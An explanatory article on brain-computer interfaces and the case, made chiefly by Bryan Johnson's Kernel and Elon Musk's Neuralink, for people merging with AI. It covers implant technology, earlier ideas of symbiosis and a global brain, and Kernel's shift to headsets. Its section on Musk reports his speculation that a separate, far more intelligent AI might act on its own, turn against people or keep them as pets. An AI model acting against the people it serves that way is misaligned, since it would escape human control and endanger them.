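# The case for merging with AI made by brain-computer interface companies since 2016

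## Brain-computer interfaces and the idea of a global brain before 2016

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity and turns it into commands or text, stimulates the brain, or does both. Since 2016, the founders of several BCI companies have argued that people should use these devices to merge with artificial intelligence (AI). They expect AI to surpass human minds in most things, and they say people exchange information with machines far too slowly through fingers, voices and eyes. A faster link to the brain, they argue, would let people keep pace. Some add that it would make AI safer. Bryan Johnson made a version of this argument in his plans for Kernel, Elon Musk in his plans for Neuralink, and Sam Altman in his essay "The Merge".

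The argument developed around brain-computer interfaces, which researchers had designed for people with paralysis. It also draws on, or at least resembles, two older ideas: a working partnership between a person and a computer, and a "global brain" made up of all people and the networks that connect them.

### How a brain-computer interface works

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, or spikes. When a person tries to move a hand or say a word, neurons in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement, fire in a different pattern for each movement. A BCI needs electrodes close enough to detect the firing, software trained to match patterns to intended movements or words, and a computer that acts on the result.

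*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system in detail. Its user is a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. ALS had paralysed him and left his speech very hard to understand. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. The equipment samples the voltage at every electrode 30,000 times a second. Software filters the signal, counts a spike whenever the voltage crosses a threshold, and measures the signal's power in the frequency band where spikes occur. These two measurements from each of the 256 electrodes produce 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.

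Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses this stream to estimate the probability that the man is trying to produce each of the 39 speech sounds (phonemes) of American English, or is silent. A language model then searches for the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000, and the words appear on a screen. A synthesizer can read them aloud in a voice modelled on the man's voice before his illness. To train the network, the researchers showed him sentences and had him try to say them, so the software could correct its estimates against the known text. It keeps adjusting during use because the signals change over time. Separate decoders use the same electrodes to turn imagined movements of the right hand into cursor movements and clicks.

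Over nearly two years, the man used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, averaging 56 words a minute, compared with about six using a head-operated mouse. He rated 53% of his sentences as entirely right at the first attempt and 92% as at least mostly right, counting those he corrected. When he copied sentences from a screen, word accuracy passed 99%. The result comes from one person, so how far it applies to others is unknown. The system also required cables running through his scalp and about 20 minutes of setup each day. The electrodes recorded his brain activity as he tried to say words he had chosen, so his success is not evidence that a BCI can read thoughts a person has not put into words.

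### Reading, writing, and the difference a healthy user makes

Engineers often call recording from the brain "reading" and stimulating it "writing". Writing has the longer history in medicine. In deep brain stimulation, electrodes deliver electrical pulses to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved the treatment in 1997, and more than 244,000 patients have benefited from it, according to *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* (Jha, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The pulses change how a circuit behaves but do not carry a message. Some newer systems both read and write. *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander, June 2026) reported that a stroke patient with an implant from the German company CorTec had controlled a computer through the same hardware that stimulated the brain to support recovery of movement. Neither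 deep brain stimulation nor the CorTec implant writes a word or an idea into the brain, which a full two-way merger with AI would presumably require.

Some BCIs don't require surgery. External devices pick up brain signals through the scalp, after the skull has filtered them and the activity of many neurons has blurred together. Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues (2023) explain in *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study* that electrodes inside the skull avoid much of this loss. Patrick-Krueger, Burkhart and Contreras-Vidal describe the trade-offs of implants in *The state of clinical trials of implantable brain–computer interfaces*. Arrays that penetrate the cortex can record individual neurons, but some become unusable within three years while others last four or longer. Sheets of electrodes laid on the brain's surface provoke a weaker reaction from the tissue but give a coarser signal.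 Doctors insert a third design through the jugular vein into a blood vessel beside the brain, without opening the skull.

A device that restores a lost ability can still be useless for augmentation, which means giving a healthy person a new ability. Card and colleagues' system restored conversation to a man whose best alternatives allowed him six or seven words a minute. Someone who can talk and type would find it slower and less accurate than talking, and would need brain surgery to get it. An implant for healthy people therefore has to outperform their voice and hands by enough to justify the operation.

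### Human implants before 2016

The field was small and almost wholly restorative in purpose. According to *Brain Computer Interface Technology*, a review of the field's first international meeting, no more than six groups were active in 1995 and more than 20 by 2000, and interest came mainly from the hope of helping people with severe motor disabilities to communicate. Patrick-Krueger and colleagues date the first long-term human implant to 1998, when a group at the Georgia Institute of Technology implanted an electrode in a person who had had a stroke. Most later trials used the Utah array, a platform four millimetres square with 96 working electrodes, which a surgeon drives into the upper layers of the cortex with a pneumatic tool. The company Cyberkinetics received FDA permission to test the array in people in 2004, and four people with tetraplegia joined its pilot trial, according to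 BrainGate, the research programme that grew out of it. The first two could open e-mail and control a television with a cursor. One of them, a 25-year-old man with a spinal cord injury, reached between 73% and 95% of his targets, taking 2.5 seconds on average, according to the review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*. By 2012 a BrainGate participant was steering a robotic arm to reach, grasp and feed herself. By the end of 2013 only 16 people had received implants of this kind, in four research groups. From 2014, large public programmes in the United States and Europe brought in new groups.

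The safety record from these years is good for the people who received implants. Rubin and colleagues followed 14 people who received BrainGate implants between 2004 and 2021 and found 68 adverse events related to the device, about half of them skin problems around the connector on the scalp. Six events were serious, but no event required surgeons to remove a device or caused death or lasting disability. Two participants, both with earlier brain injuries, had seizures within days of the operation. Rubin and colleagues judge the balance of risk and benefit favourable "in appropriately selected individuals", by which they mean people with severe paralysis. A healthy volunteer would face similar surgical risks but have no lost ability to regain.

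### The medical framing of most companies

By the end of 2023 the count had risen to 67 people in 21 research groups, and no regulator had approved an implanted BCI for sale. That changed in March 2026, when China cleared a system from Neuracle. In *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, Chu calls it the first invasive BCI permitted for clinical use. Dent (2026) reported in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* that the FDA allowed Neuralink to start a "pivotal" trial in patients with ALS in November 2026. Companies run pivotal trials to support an application for approval.

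Most companies describe their devices in the same medical terms. Blackrock Neurotech, which makes the Utah array, says in *We transform possibility into reality* that it wants people with paralysis and other disorders to "walk, talk, hear, see, and feel again". Synchron, the company behind the blood-vessel design, says its first mission is to help 15 million people with motor impairment and its second is to help 500 million with cognitive decline. Precision Neuroscience, whose co-founder Ben Rapoport was also on Neuralink's founding team, describes itself in *Our story* as "laser-focused on human health" and plans to begin with severe paralysis.

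The exceptions are in what these companies write about the longer term. Synchron's vision is to "restore, extend and protect human agency", which it calls increasingly relevant "as intelligence accelerates around us". Precision Neuroscience heads its website *Connecting human and artificial intelligence*. Paradromics, a Texas company whose implant records individual neurons, has gone further by adding enhancement to its stated purpose. Before its clinical study began, that purpose was "to restore human capabilities"; by September 2026 it was to "restore and enhance human capabilities". The company's *Platform* page lists "direct AI integration" among future uses and raises the possibility of vision that detects heat. Its current mission combines restoring lost capability with "unlocking the full potential of human intelligence".

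So far, only the companies' language has changed. The first participant in Paradromics' study is a woman with motor neuron disease, and in September the company announced that she had talked to her grandchildren on the telephone. None of these mission statements makes the stronger claim that people must merge with AI or fall behind it. Synchron's remark about accelerating intelligence comes closest.

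### Licklider's "Man-Computer Symbiosis"

Musk uses "symbiosis" to mean a link so close that the AI works as part of the person. The American psychologist and computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider had used the word for something looser more than half a century earlier. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) takes the term from biology, using the example of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larvae feed inside the tree, and neither species can do without the other. Licklider hoped people and computers would form a partnership that close. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results. Computers would do the routine work in between, such as plotting graphs, running simulations and testing the hypotheses against data.

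Licklider's evidence was a small study of himself. In 1957 he tried to keep track of his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once, he spent several hours calculating before he could compare six experiments, and then saw what he needed within seconds. He conceded that a sample of one was inadequate. The obstacle was clerical labour, which a computer could take over without any new route into the brain. Licklider described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices", but added that their nervous systems have many channels active at once. The advances he asked for were in computer memory, programming languages, and input and output equipment. He thought a large computer was too fast and too costly for one person, so he proposed that many users share it.

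Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. He called it "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much militarily significant thinking before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He expected humans to set the goals "at least in the early years". He valued the interim for its own sake, as potentially the most creative period in intellectual history, and did not suggest that a tighter coupling would prolong it.

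### The global brain

The global brain is an idea about humanity as a whole, whereas Licklider was concerned with what a person and a computer could do together. The Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen, in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, uses the phrase as a metaphor for the intelligent network that people form with their computers, their stores of knowledge and the links between them. No one controls such a network, and its intelligence lies in the interactions among its parts. Heylighen traces the comparison of society to a living body back to Aristotle, but four twentieth-century versions matter most here.

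Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, held that evolution produces ever more complex and conscious beings. He believed that the next stage after the biosphere is the noosphere, a worldwide web of thought and communication in which human minds would unite into a kind of super-consciousness. The Vatican suppressed these views, and his major works came out only after his death in 1955.

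*World Brain* (1938), by the novelist H.G. Wells, proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia, with a large staff to index all human knowledge, keep it up to date and open it to everyone. It would serve as a memory and a reference service, without a mind of its own. Wells expected shared knowledge to give humanity a common purpose and so lead to peace.

Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, coined the expression "global brain" in his 1982 book *The Awakening Earth*, also known as *The Global Brain*. He compared society to an organism and saw meditation and similar practices as ways to bring people into closer harmony. He also argued that the world's population was approaching the number of neurons in a brain, which he put at about ten billion. Heylighen dismisses this as a coarse analogy and notes that later estimates put the number of neurons nearer 100 billion.

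In 1996 Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen proposed that the World Wide Web could work as a "super-brain" if it learned from its users. When many people followed the same sequence of links, the web would strengthen those links, much as connections between neurons strengthen with use, and eventually replace them with a single direct link. The web would come to anticipate what people wanted to know. Valentin Turchin, a computer scientist whose work Heylighen built on, expected people to connect their nervous systems directly, but Heylighen and Bollen's proposal only required people to click on links. The idea was still attracting researchers in 2015, when CLEA, Heylighen's research centre in Brussels, held a conference on it in Vienna.

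Heylighen is also one of the idea's more careful critics. In 1995, he and the social scientist Donald Campbell concluded that humanity was not yet a superorganism. Transitions such as single cells combining into bodies, or individuals into societies, are rare because a group needs a way to stop free riders from living off everyone else's effort. Heylighen thinks shared culture and global communication can help stop them, but he sees wishful thinking in versions of the idea that treat more communication as enough to create a global brain.

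## Kernel and the plan to enhance human intelligence

Bryan Johnson, an American entrepreneur, founded Kernel in 2016 to improve the individual human brain. Three years earlier he had sold his payments company, Braintree, to PayPal for $800 million. His partner at Kernel was Theodore Berger, a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California who had spent more than 20 years on an implant to restore memory. According to Inverse's *Kernel's Neural Implants Could Boost Failing Human Brains*, they planned to start with people whose memory was failing after strokes, concussions or Alzheimer's disease, and to develop a more general implant later.

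Johnson's interest went beyond medicine from the outset. BioSpace's *Putting A Computer In Your Brain Is No Longer Science Fiction*, which carries the opening of a Washington Post profile, says he aimed to supercharge the brain so that people could keep up with machines. In October 2016 he announced he was committing $100 million to Kernel. Lifeboat Foundation's *Kernel’s Quest to Enhance Human Intelligence* reproduces part of the announcement, in which he promised "the world’s first neural prosthetic for human intelligence enhancement" and called the opportunity "time sensitive". According to later accounts, he contributed about half the pledge himself. Kernel (2025) gives $50 million, and Newsio's *Kernel Helmet That Is Claimed to Read Human Mind Starts Shipping* reported that he had raised about $110 million, half of it his own.

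### How the memory prosthesis works

The hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, creates new long-term memories of events. Signals cross it in stages, including a step from a region called CA3 to another called CA1. If damage breaks that connection, CA3 may still respond to an experience, but CA1 no longer sends on the pattern of activity that the rest of the brain needs to store it. Berger's prosthesis carries the signal around the break. *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* (2014), a paper from his group, distinguishes a memory prosthesis, whose input and output are both brain signals, from a robotic arm or an artificial ear, which connects the brain to the outside world.

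*Memory Prosthesis* describes the device's three parts: electrodes that record spikes from CA3, a chip that predicts when the neurons in CA1 should fire, and electrodes that stimulate CA1 accordingly. For each CA1 neuron, the chip keeps a running total:

w = u + a + n

Here u is the electrical potential that recent input spikes produce, a is the after-effect of the neuron's own recent spikes, and n is random noise. When w reaches a threshold, the model counts a spike and the device delivers a pulse. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* notes that deep brain stimulation typically repeats a fixed pattern. This device instead computes its pattern from what the brain is doing. The model learns only which outputs normally follow which inputs, and nothing in the calculation represents what a memory is about.

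The group first tested the prosthesis in rats that had learned to remember one option and choose the other after a delay. With the CA3–CA1 connection chemically damaged, the rats succeeded less than half the time, but the prosthesis raised their success rate to more than 90%. In a 2012 trial, monkeys practised a picture-matching game for two years and reached about 75% accuracy. Inverse reported that they did about 10% better when Berger's team stimulated their brains with patterns recorded during correct answers.

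Robert Hampson of Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center, Berger and their colleagues published the first human test in 2018. The eight participants had epilepsy and already had electrodes in their brains to find the source of their seizures. Each participant saw an image, waited while the screen went blank, and then picked the image out from several. The researchers fitted the model to recordings from correct trials and used it to stimulate CA1 while the participant looked at a new image. Performance rose 37% above baseline. In a second test, participants had to recognise photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and performance rose 35%.

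These are large effects in a very small group, on one kind of task. In the human test, the stimulation assisted a hippocampus that was still working, whereas in the rats it had replaced a broken connection. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* (2026) reports that it remains unclear how far the benefit generalises. The teams behind the prosthesis also acknowledge in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (2022) that stimulation which depends on surviving circuits may stop working once disease has destroyed enough of them. That would be a serious limit in Alzheimer's disease, one of Kernel's first targets.

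A later experiment is more discouraging for enhancement. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tested fixed stimulation patterns meant to strengthen memory for particular categories of image. Performance changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, and memory improved in almost twice as many of these cases as it worsened. Nearly all the gains came from patients whose memory was already impaired and who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. The technique may therefore restore memory, but there is little reason yet to expect it to raise a healthy person's memory above normal.

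### Johnson's case for human intelligence

On its 2016 website, Kernel abbreviated human intelligence as HI, a counterpart to AI. The company wanted people to "maintain and expand our authorial power" and described the advanced intelligence of the future as "a collaboration between the natural and the artificial". It planned its first applications for patients with cognitive disorders.

Johnson expanded on the argument in an interview for proto.life's *It’s On! The Race to Wire the Brain* in April 2017. He called intelligence "the most powerful and precious resource". He argued that humans decide which animals live, die out or become pets because they are the most intelligent species, that they do not negotiate with cows or chickens, and that they are now creating another form of intelligence. When Johnson asked dinner guests what would matter most for humanity over the next 50 years, they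 named education, climate science and government, but never the brain that all of these depend on. He thought AI was improving faster than people's ability to work with their own brains. If that continued, machines might be "incredibly intelligent" by 2027 and people less and less intelligent by comparison. He concluded that people should work on their own intelligence with as much enthusiasm as they bring to AI.

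Johnson did not present this as a defence against hostile machines. "I'm not suggesting that AI is coming to get us," he told the interviewer. He thought the stories people tell about a technology influence what they build, and he preferred the example of President Kennedy, who proposed going to the moon without presenting the moon as a threat. In Ford's book of interviews, *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), he called AI "the best thing since sliced bread" and said people could not unlock the brain without it. Musk, by contrast, cited the danger of AI as a reason for brain implants.

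Johnson's argument differs from a defence against AI because most of it would still stand if AI were harmless. He blamed the world's weak response to climate change on a "flaw in our programming" that makes people care more about the present than the future. Education and persuasion already try to correct such flaws, he said, and he asked why we shouldn't "go to the source code". Some of his other remarks blur the distinction. He was warning of what happens to the less intelligent party when he brought up cows and chickens. In the same interview he called the coming changes a "tsunami", and when the interviewer objected that this was a scary word, he said that failing to prepare could be "kind of devastating".

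Johnson used "neural code" to mean the patterns of activity through which the brain works, and he wanted to read and rewrite them. Berger's device reproduces the output of one small circuit during memory formation. Changing how much a person cares about the future would require an understanding of motivation that neither the rat nor the human experiments provide. Such a change also wouldn't solve a collective problem unless a great many people accepted it, including people who see nothing wrong with their priorities. This need for wide acceptance is in tension with Kernel's promise that each person would have more authorial power.

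Johnson's central claim was that society neglects human intelligence while it pours effort into the artificial kind. He mainly wanted people to have better memory, judgement and foresight, which a faster connection to machines would not provide by itself. Bandwidth therefore plays a smaller part in his argument. In an October 2016 essay for TechCrunch, he complained that screens, keyboards and voice commands restrict people's contact with intelligent machines. He added that people have little access to their own brains, which limits their ability to "co-evolve" with machines. Altman used the same word the following year for a process he thought had already begun.

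That claim is a reasonable argument for spending more on neuroscience, but a weaker argument that people could keep pace with AI. Even if an implant raised a healthy person's memory by a third, that would be a one-time gain, while AI systems would keep improving every year. To stay level, people would need enhancements that improved at a similar rate, and Johnson offered no mechanism for this beyond the hope that scientists would learn to program the brain. He also acknowledged the risk of inequality, comparing an implant to a private boarding school and conceding that the implant could be a more powerful source of advantage. He said he could not yet share any details of how Kernel would make it available to billions of people.

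### From implants to headsets

Kernel changed direction within months. In February, Johnson (2017) announced in *Kernel Acquires KRS to Build Next-Generation Neural Interfaces* that the company would buy the clinical programme of Kendall Research Systems (KRS), a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). KRS's founder, Christian Wentz, would lead product development. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone became chief strategy officer, and the MIT professor Ed Boyden became senior scientific adviser. Berger, whom Kernel had introduced as its chief science officer the previous year, does not appear in the announcement. He left the company, and his research on the prosthesis continued at his university.

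Kernel's new priority was an interface that could "capture substantially more data" from the brain. Johnson used the phrase "high bandwidth" to describe raw recordings that would help scientists study the brain and treat disease, and did not mention faster communication between a person and an AI system. He listed Parkinson's disease, depression and paralysis among the likely uses, then learning, memory and imagination. Neurotech Reports' *Building Better Brains* (2017) compared the strategy to that of the early Google, which had seemed more interested in gathering data and building a platform than in rushing out a product. Johnson had told the newsletter's conference a few months earlier that tools for treating brain disorders might also enhance healthy brains. Even so, Kernel had changed the order of its work and was now concentrating on reading from the brain, whereas Berger's prosthesis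 had to write to the brain to be useful.

Kernel next switched from implants to devices that sit outside the skull. Kernel says it compared every method of measuring the brain for usefulness, scalability and ease of use, and that its engineers began work on an optical headset in 2018. In May 2020 it launched a research service based on two devices, Flux and Flow. Flux used sensors filled with alkali vapour to detect the magnetic fields that groups of neurons produce. Flow uses near-infrared light to measure blood in the outer brain. Only Flow became a product.

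Flow sends pulses of light through the scalp and skull and times the photons that come back. Photons that return later have generally travelled deeper. How much light blood absorbs depends on how much oxygen it carries, so the measurements show where blood flow and oxygen levels are changing. Those changes indicate where neurons have been active. Kernel says the current headset has 3,500 measurement channels, and its *Brain data for the next wave of AI* puts the sampling rate at 4.7 times a second. Card and colleagues' speech implant samples thousands of times faster and records neurons' spikes directly. Blood flow takes seconds to respond to neural activity, so faster sampling would not make Flow a speech decoder. In *Real-time visualization and inference of Kernel Flow TD-NIRS data*, a 2025 demonstration, a simple model used the headset's signals to classify in real time whether the wearer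 was hearing language or noise.

The Flow headset avoids surgery but cannot stimulate the brain, so it cannot restore a memory or program a neural code. Kernel still kept its broader ambitions for a while after the change. The Milken Institute's later biography, *Bryan Johnson*, describes the company's non-invasive interfaces as a way to expand human cognition and improve interaction between people and machines. Uranga's *Kernel Raises $53M in Quest to Hack Humans with Brain-Reading Machines* reported that when Kernel raised the money in 2020, it hoped the technology would, among other things, improve AI for difficult tasks such as computer vision. Under that plan, brain data would help improve AI, whereas Kernel's original aim was to help people keep up with it.

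The first customers were mostly researchers. In November 2020 Johnson offered 40 Flow devices to selected applicants for $5,000 each and said Kernel would give away another ten, according to Neurotech Reports' *kernel flow brain sensing device*. Newsio put the price at $50,000 when the helmets began shipping more widely. Johnson handed the chief executive job to Ryan Field in early 2023, and Kernel shipped a second version of the headset to researchers within the year, according to its newsletter.

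### What Kernel sells now

Kernel launched its first wellness products in the autumn of 2025, with five clinics offering scans. A seven-minute scan gives customers a "Brain Age" score, which is 36.9 "kernel years" on a sample report from Kernel (2025). A 30-minute cognition test combines brain measurements with performance on tasks and compares the customer with other people. Kernel's *Join the frontier of brain health* lists equipment rental for clinics at $2,500 to $10,500 per system a month, before discounts for annual subscriptions. The company recommends repeated scans to track the effects of treatment or lifestyle changes.

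Kernel is also developing medical tests, including one to predict which patients with depression will benefit from transcranial magnetic stimulation, which applies magnetic pulses through the scalp. Kernel (2024) reported interim results from 30 patients, of whom 17 had responded or recovered fully and 13 had not responded. Measurements taken before treatment predicted the outcome with 87% accuracy, or about 26 patients out of 30. Predicting that every patient would respond would have been correct for 17. The result is promising but needs confirmation in new patients. If it holds up, the test will help doctors choose a treatment, a very different use from the intelligence prosthesis Kernel planned in 2016.

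The company's account of its purpose has changed along with its products. In 2016 Johnson described measuring the brain as a step towards reprogramming it. Kernel now says it was founded "to improve the way we measure the brain", and in its 2025 newsletter it boasts of "no sci-fi fantasies". In *Developing the future of brain health*, Field's team says it wants to make brain health "measurable, actionable, and accessible". Kernel still serves healthy people, and in *Defining the future of brain health* it advertises its cognition test as the only tracker designed for healthy brains, but the test measures their abilities without improving them. Kernel's marketing still mentions AI, chiefly as a market for brain data.

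Johnson became better known for trying to slow his own ageing, a project he discussed with *MIT Technology Review* as the basis of a new religion for an age of advanced AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Technology Review jumps the shark*, objected that the interview contained no explanation of how a religion would protect anyone from superintelligent AI. Marcus also pointed to Johnson's admission that he "gave himself over to algorithm", which is hard to reconcile with the authorial power that Kernel had once promised to expand.

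## Elon Musk's argument for symbiosis with AI

Unlike Johnson, who said he was not warning anyone about AI, Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, began with a warning. In 2014 he called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and in December 2015 he co-founded OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory meant to spread the benefits of AI widely, according to Digital Trends' *Elon Musk thinks we should insert ‘neural laces’ into our brains* (2016). He then proposed another response to the danger, a brain implant that would join people to AI, and founded Neuralink in 2016 to develop it. He was still making the case on Chinese state television in September 2026.

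Over those ten years, Musk hardly changed his conclusion that people need a much faster link between their brains and their computers, but his reasons for it and the kind of AI he had in mind did change.

### The first statements, 2016 and 2017

Musk argued for symbiosis with AI in June 2016, in an interview at the Code Conference, a technology event in California. According to Business Insider, he expected AI to treat people as pets even in the mildest case. "I don't love the idea of being a house cat, but what's the solution?" he said, as ScienceAlert reported. His solution was a "neural lace", a name he took from Iain Banks's science fiction. He describes the brain as having two layers: the limbic system, which he treats as the seat of instinct, and the cortex, which thinks and plans. The neural lace would add a third, digital layer. He wanted someone to build it and said that he probably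 should if nobody else did.

By September 2016, Musk was more concerned with who would control AI. In *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, Altman (2016) asked him what a good future with AI would look like. Musk replied that the immediate danger was more a person using AI badly, perhaps a dictator who had stolen it from a more careful owner, than an AI with a will of its own. He wanted many people to have the technology, which was why he, Altman and others had founded OpenAI. He also wanted a fast connection to the cortex, and said that letting anyone who wished merge with AI would solve the control problem, which is how to keep a very capable AI under human direction. Nobody would need to fear a dictator AI "because we are the AI, collectively".

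In February 2017 Musk made the argument at the World Government Summit in Dubai. He said that computers communicate at a trillion bits a second and people at about ten, and that a high-bandwidth link to the brain "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem", as ITPro's *Elon Musk* reported. By the usefulness problem he meant that people might have nothing left to contribute, a fear that Fortune (2017) also took from the talk. He also urged leaders from 139 nations to monitor AI closely, according to the summit's *Elon Musk warns global governments about the future* (2017).

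### The argument step by step

The fullest version comes from interviews Musk gave the writer Tim Urban, who published them that year in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*. Musk never set the argument out formally, but it has seven premises:

1. AI will surpass human intelligence by a wide margin.
2. Warnings and regulation will not stop people from building it.
3. People already have a digital "tertiary layer" of phones, computers and applications on top of the limbic system and the cortex.
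4. The link between the brain and this layer is too slow, above all for output, the information that people send.
5. A slow link leaves AI separate from people.
6. A separate AI that is far more intelligent than people is more likely to turn on them.
7. If a great many people are each joined to an AI, they can check one another, and no single person or AI can easily dominate.

Musk concluded that people should widen the link between brains and computers until AI works as part of each person, which he calls symbiosis. He did not want superintelligence to get far ahead of the technology for merging with it. When Tim Urban asked why he had not chosen genetics instead, Musk said it was too slow, because a human takes 20 years to grow up.

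**AI will surpass people.** Musk's evidence in 2017 was AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go. It had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five, and a year later it was beating the best players every time. He expected AI to win at games with more and more possible moves, and eventually to handle the real world, where the number of possible moves is greatest. Success at games alone was weak evidence that AI would surpass people, but later progress in AI has made this the easiest of his premises to accept.

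Musk's case for haste depends heavily on the premise that nobody will stop the development of superintelligent AI. In 2015 he had told Urban that people shouldn't build it at all. Two years later he said his warnings had had "no impact", so he would try to help develop it well. In his 2018 interview for Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said regulation was slow and linear while the threat grew exponentially. If governments could slow AI down, there would be more time to test implants and less reason to put them in healthy people. Musk has also helped to make the premise true, since his company xAI develops the AI model Grok.

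Musk argued that people already have a "tertiary layer" in their phones and computers. He pointed out that one person with a laptop can calculate more than a skyscraper full of people with calculators, and that leaving a phone behind feels like missing a limb. He therefore regards people as cyborgs already, and an implant as a better connection to tools they already have. But he also uses "tertiary layer" for an AI that would feel like part of the self, saying "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you." A phone only extends what its owner can do, whereas the AI Musk imagines would solve problems and might even disagree with its owner, who would experience the disagreement as an internal debate. People's attachment to their phones shows that they come to depend on tools, but it is poor evidence that another intelligence could feel like their own, which Musk said was only "conceivably"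 possible.

Musk argued that the connection between people and computers is too slow, comparing it to a "tiny straw". He said output had gone backwards, from typing with ten fingers to typing with two thumbs. He also thinks language loses information, because a speaker has to compress an idea into words and a listener has to reconstruct it. He said a direct link could pass on the idea uncompressed. His figures for the speed of human communication vary with what he is measuring. He gave ten bits a second in Dubai, less than one in 2024 as an average over a whole day, and about 100 in 2026 as a peak.

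**Musk argues that a slow link would make AI separate and dangerous.** He told Urban that with too little bandwidth, AI would "go by itself". The more it was "other", the more likely it would be to turn on people, because nobody could be sure that its aims were compatible with theirs. He hopes that with a faster link, AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system. In his account, the cortex is much more intelligent than the limbic system but spends most of its effort satisfying the limbic system's desires. This is his main example of a greater intelligence serving a lesser one, but the two also evolved together in one body, so fast communication may not be the reason the cortex serves the limbic system.

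Musk argued that if many people merged with AI, they would check one another. He said a world in which everyone came from Superman's home planet would be fine, but a single Superman with Hitler's personality would be a problem. He imagined "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" making decisions about the future together. He told Axios the aim was a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not hold a monopoly on it. Besides a fast link between brain and computer, this would require billions of people to want the implant and be able to afford it, and their AIs to be similar enough in power to restrain one another. The suppliers of the implants and the AI would also have to leave users in control.

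### From house cats to trees

Musk first used the house cat as an example of what people should avoid becoming. A year after the Code Conference, he told Urban that people would be left behind as useless or as pets unless they merged with AI, then added, "A house cat's a good outcome, by the way." By then he was more worried that AI would turn on people or that a small group would monopolise it. In 2018 he compared people to the other primates, which humans have pushed into small habitats and zoos, and called that "one possible outcome for us".

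Musk's purpose for merging changed with the danger he described. Keeping up with AI would have been enough to save people from becoming its pets, but to keep AI from acting against them, he wanted to tie it to what people collectively want. He told Urban that if AI were linked to the will of a large number of humans, it would produce results that a large number of humans desired. This is close to a democratic argument, and it gives people a role that doesn't depend on being as intelligent as AI.

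Asked in August 2024 what use humans would be to a superintelligent species, Musk told the podcaster Lex Fridman that they might be a "source of will", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. In his account, the limbic system would supply desires, and the cortex would work to satisfy them with help from the digital layer. In a benign future, he suggested, AI might simply be trying to make the human limbic system happy.

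In the same conversation, Musk made a new complaint, that even in the most benign scenario AI would get bored waiting for people to "spit out a few words". He said that for a system that communicates at terabits a second, dealing with a person would be "like talking to a tree". He repeated the comparison on 23 September 2026 in an interview with China's state broadcaster, CCTV. According to the business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), he said information exchange would be too slow even if AI was friendly and willing to serve people. He added that any technology that let people communicate faster would improve the alignment between humans and machines. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend and value.

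The tree argument is easier to accept than the one Musk gave Urban because it does not assume that a separate AI will become hostile, but it also gives people less reason to have brain surgery. If an AI already tries to help, waiting for instructions slows it down but does not obviously put anyone in danger. The remark about alignment gives a better reason, since an AI with more information about what people want is more likely to do it. But Musk's claim applies to any technology that speeds up communication, including better speech recognition, which requires no surgery.

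Musk conceded to Fridman that having to put an idea into a few words may be healthy, because it forces people to work out what matters most. He expected people with faster links to become more verbose, much as programs grew bloated when computers gained memory. He would still choose the extra capacity, but his concession further weakens the case for symbiosis. If people fill much of that capacity with padding, a thousandfold increase in speed would give an AI far less than a thousand times as much information about what they want.

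Musk has not abandoned the older argument. *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), the technology outlet 快科技's account of the CCTV interview, still describes symbiosis as Neuralink's ultimate goal and as a way to remove the danger AI poses to society.

### How sure Musk is

ITPro and Axios both ran headlines saying that humans "must" merge with AI or machines. Musk was usually more careful. At the Code Conference he said that a digital layer "seems maybe the best" solution. He told Altman that he was predicting the outcome rather than advocating it. It was only the best alternative he could think of, he said, and someone else might find a better one.

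Urban objected that a computer would still think vastly faster than a person with an implant. Musk agreed that more bandwidth would not solve every problem, but said it would help and was "directionally correct". He asked why anyone would go in any other direction.

That answer assumes that each increase in speed brings some benefit. But in the same series of interviews, Musk said that integration with AI would be "kind of pointless" at very low bandwidth. If AI becomes part of people only above some minimum speed, a slower device may help a patient enormously without making AI any safer. Musk has never said what the minimum is. Neuralink's founding team gave Urban a figure for the hardware, suggesting that an interface able to change the world would record a million neurons at once.

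### The N1 implant and who can have it

Neuralink first showed its technology in San Francisco in July 2019. The prototype used a machine resembling a cross between a microscope and a sewing machine to weave fine conductive threads into the brain, according to *Wiring the Brain for AI*. Musk spoke of helping people with disabilities and of linking people to AI.

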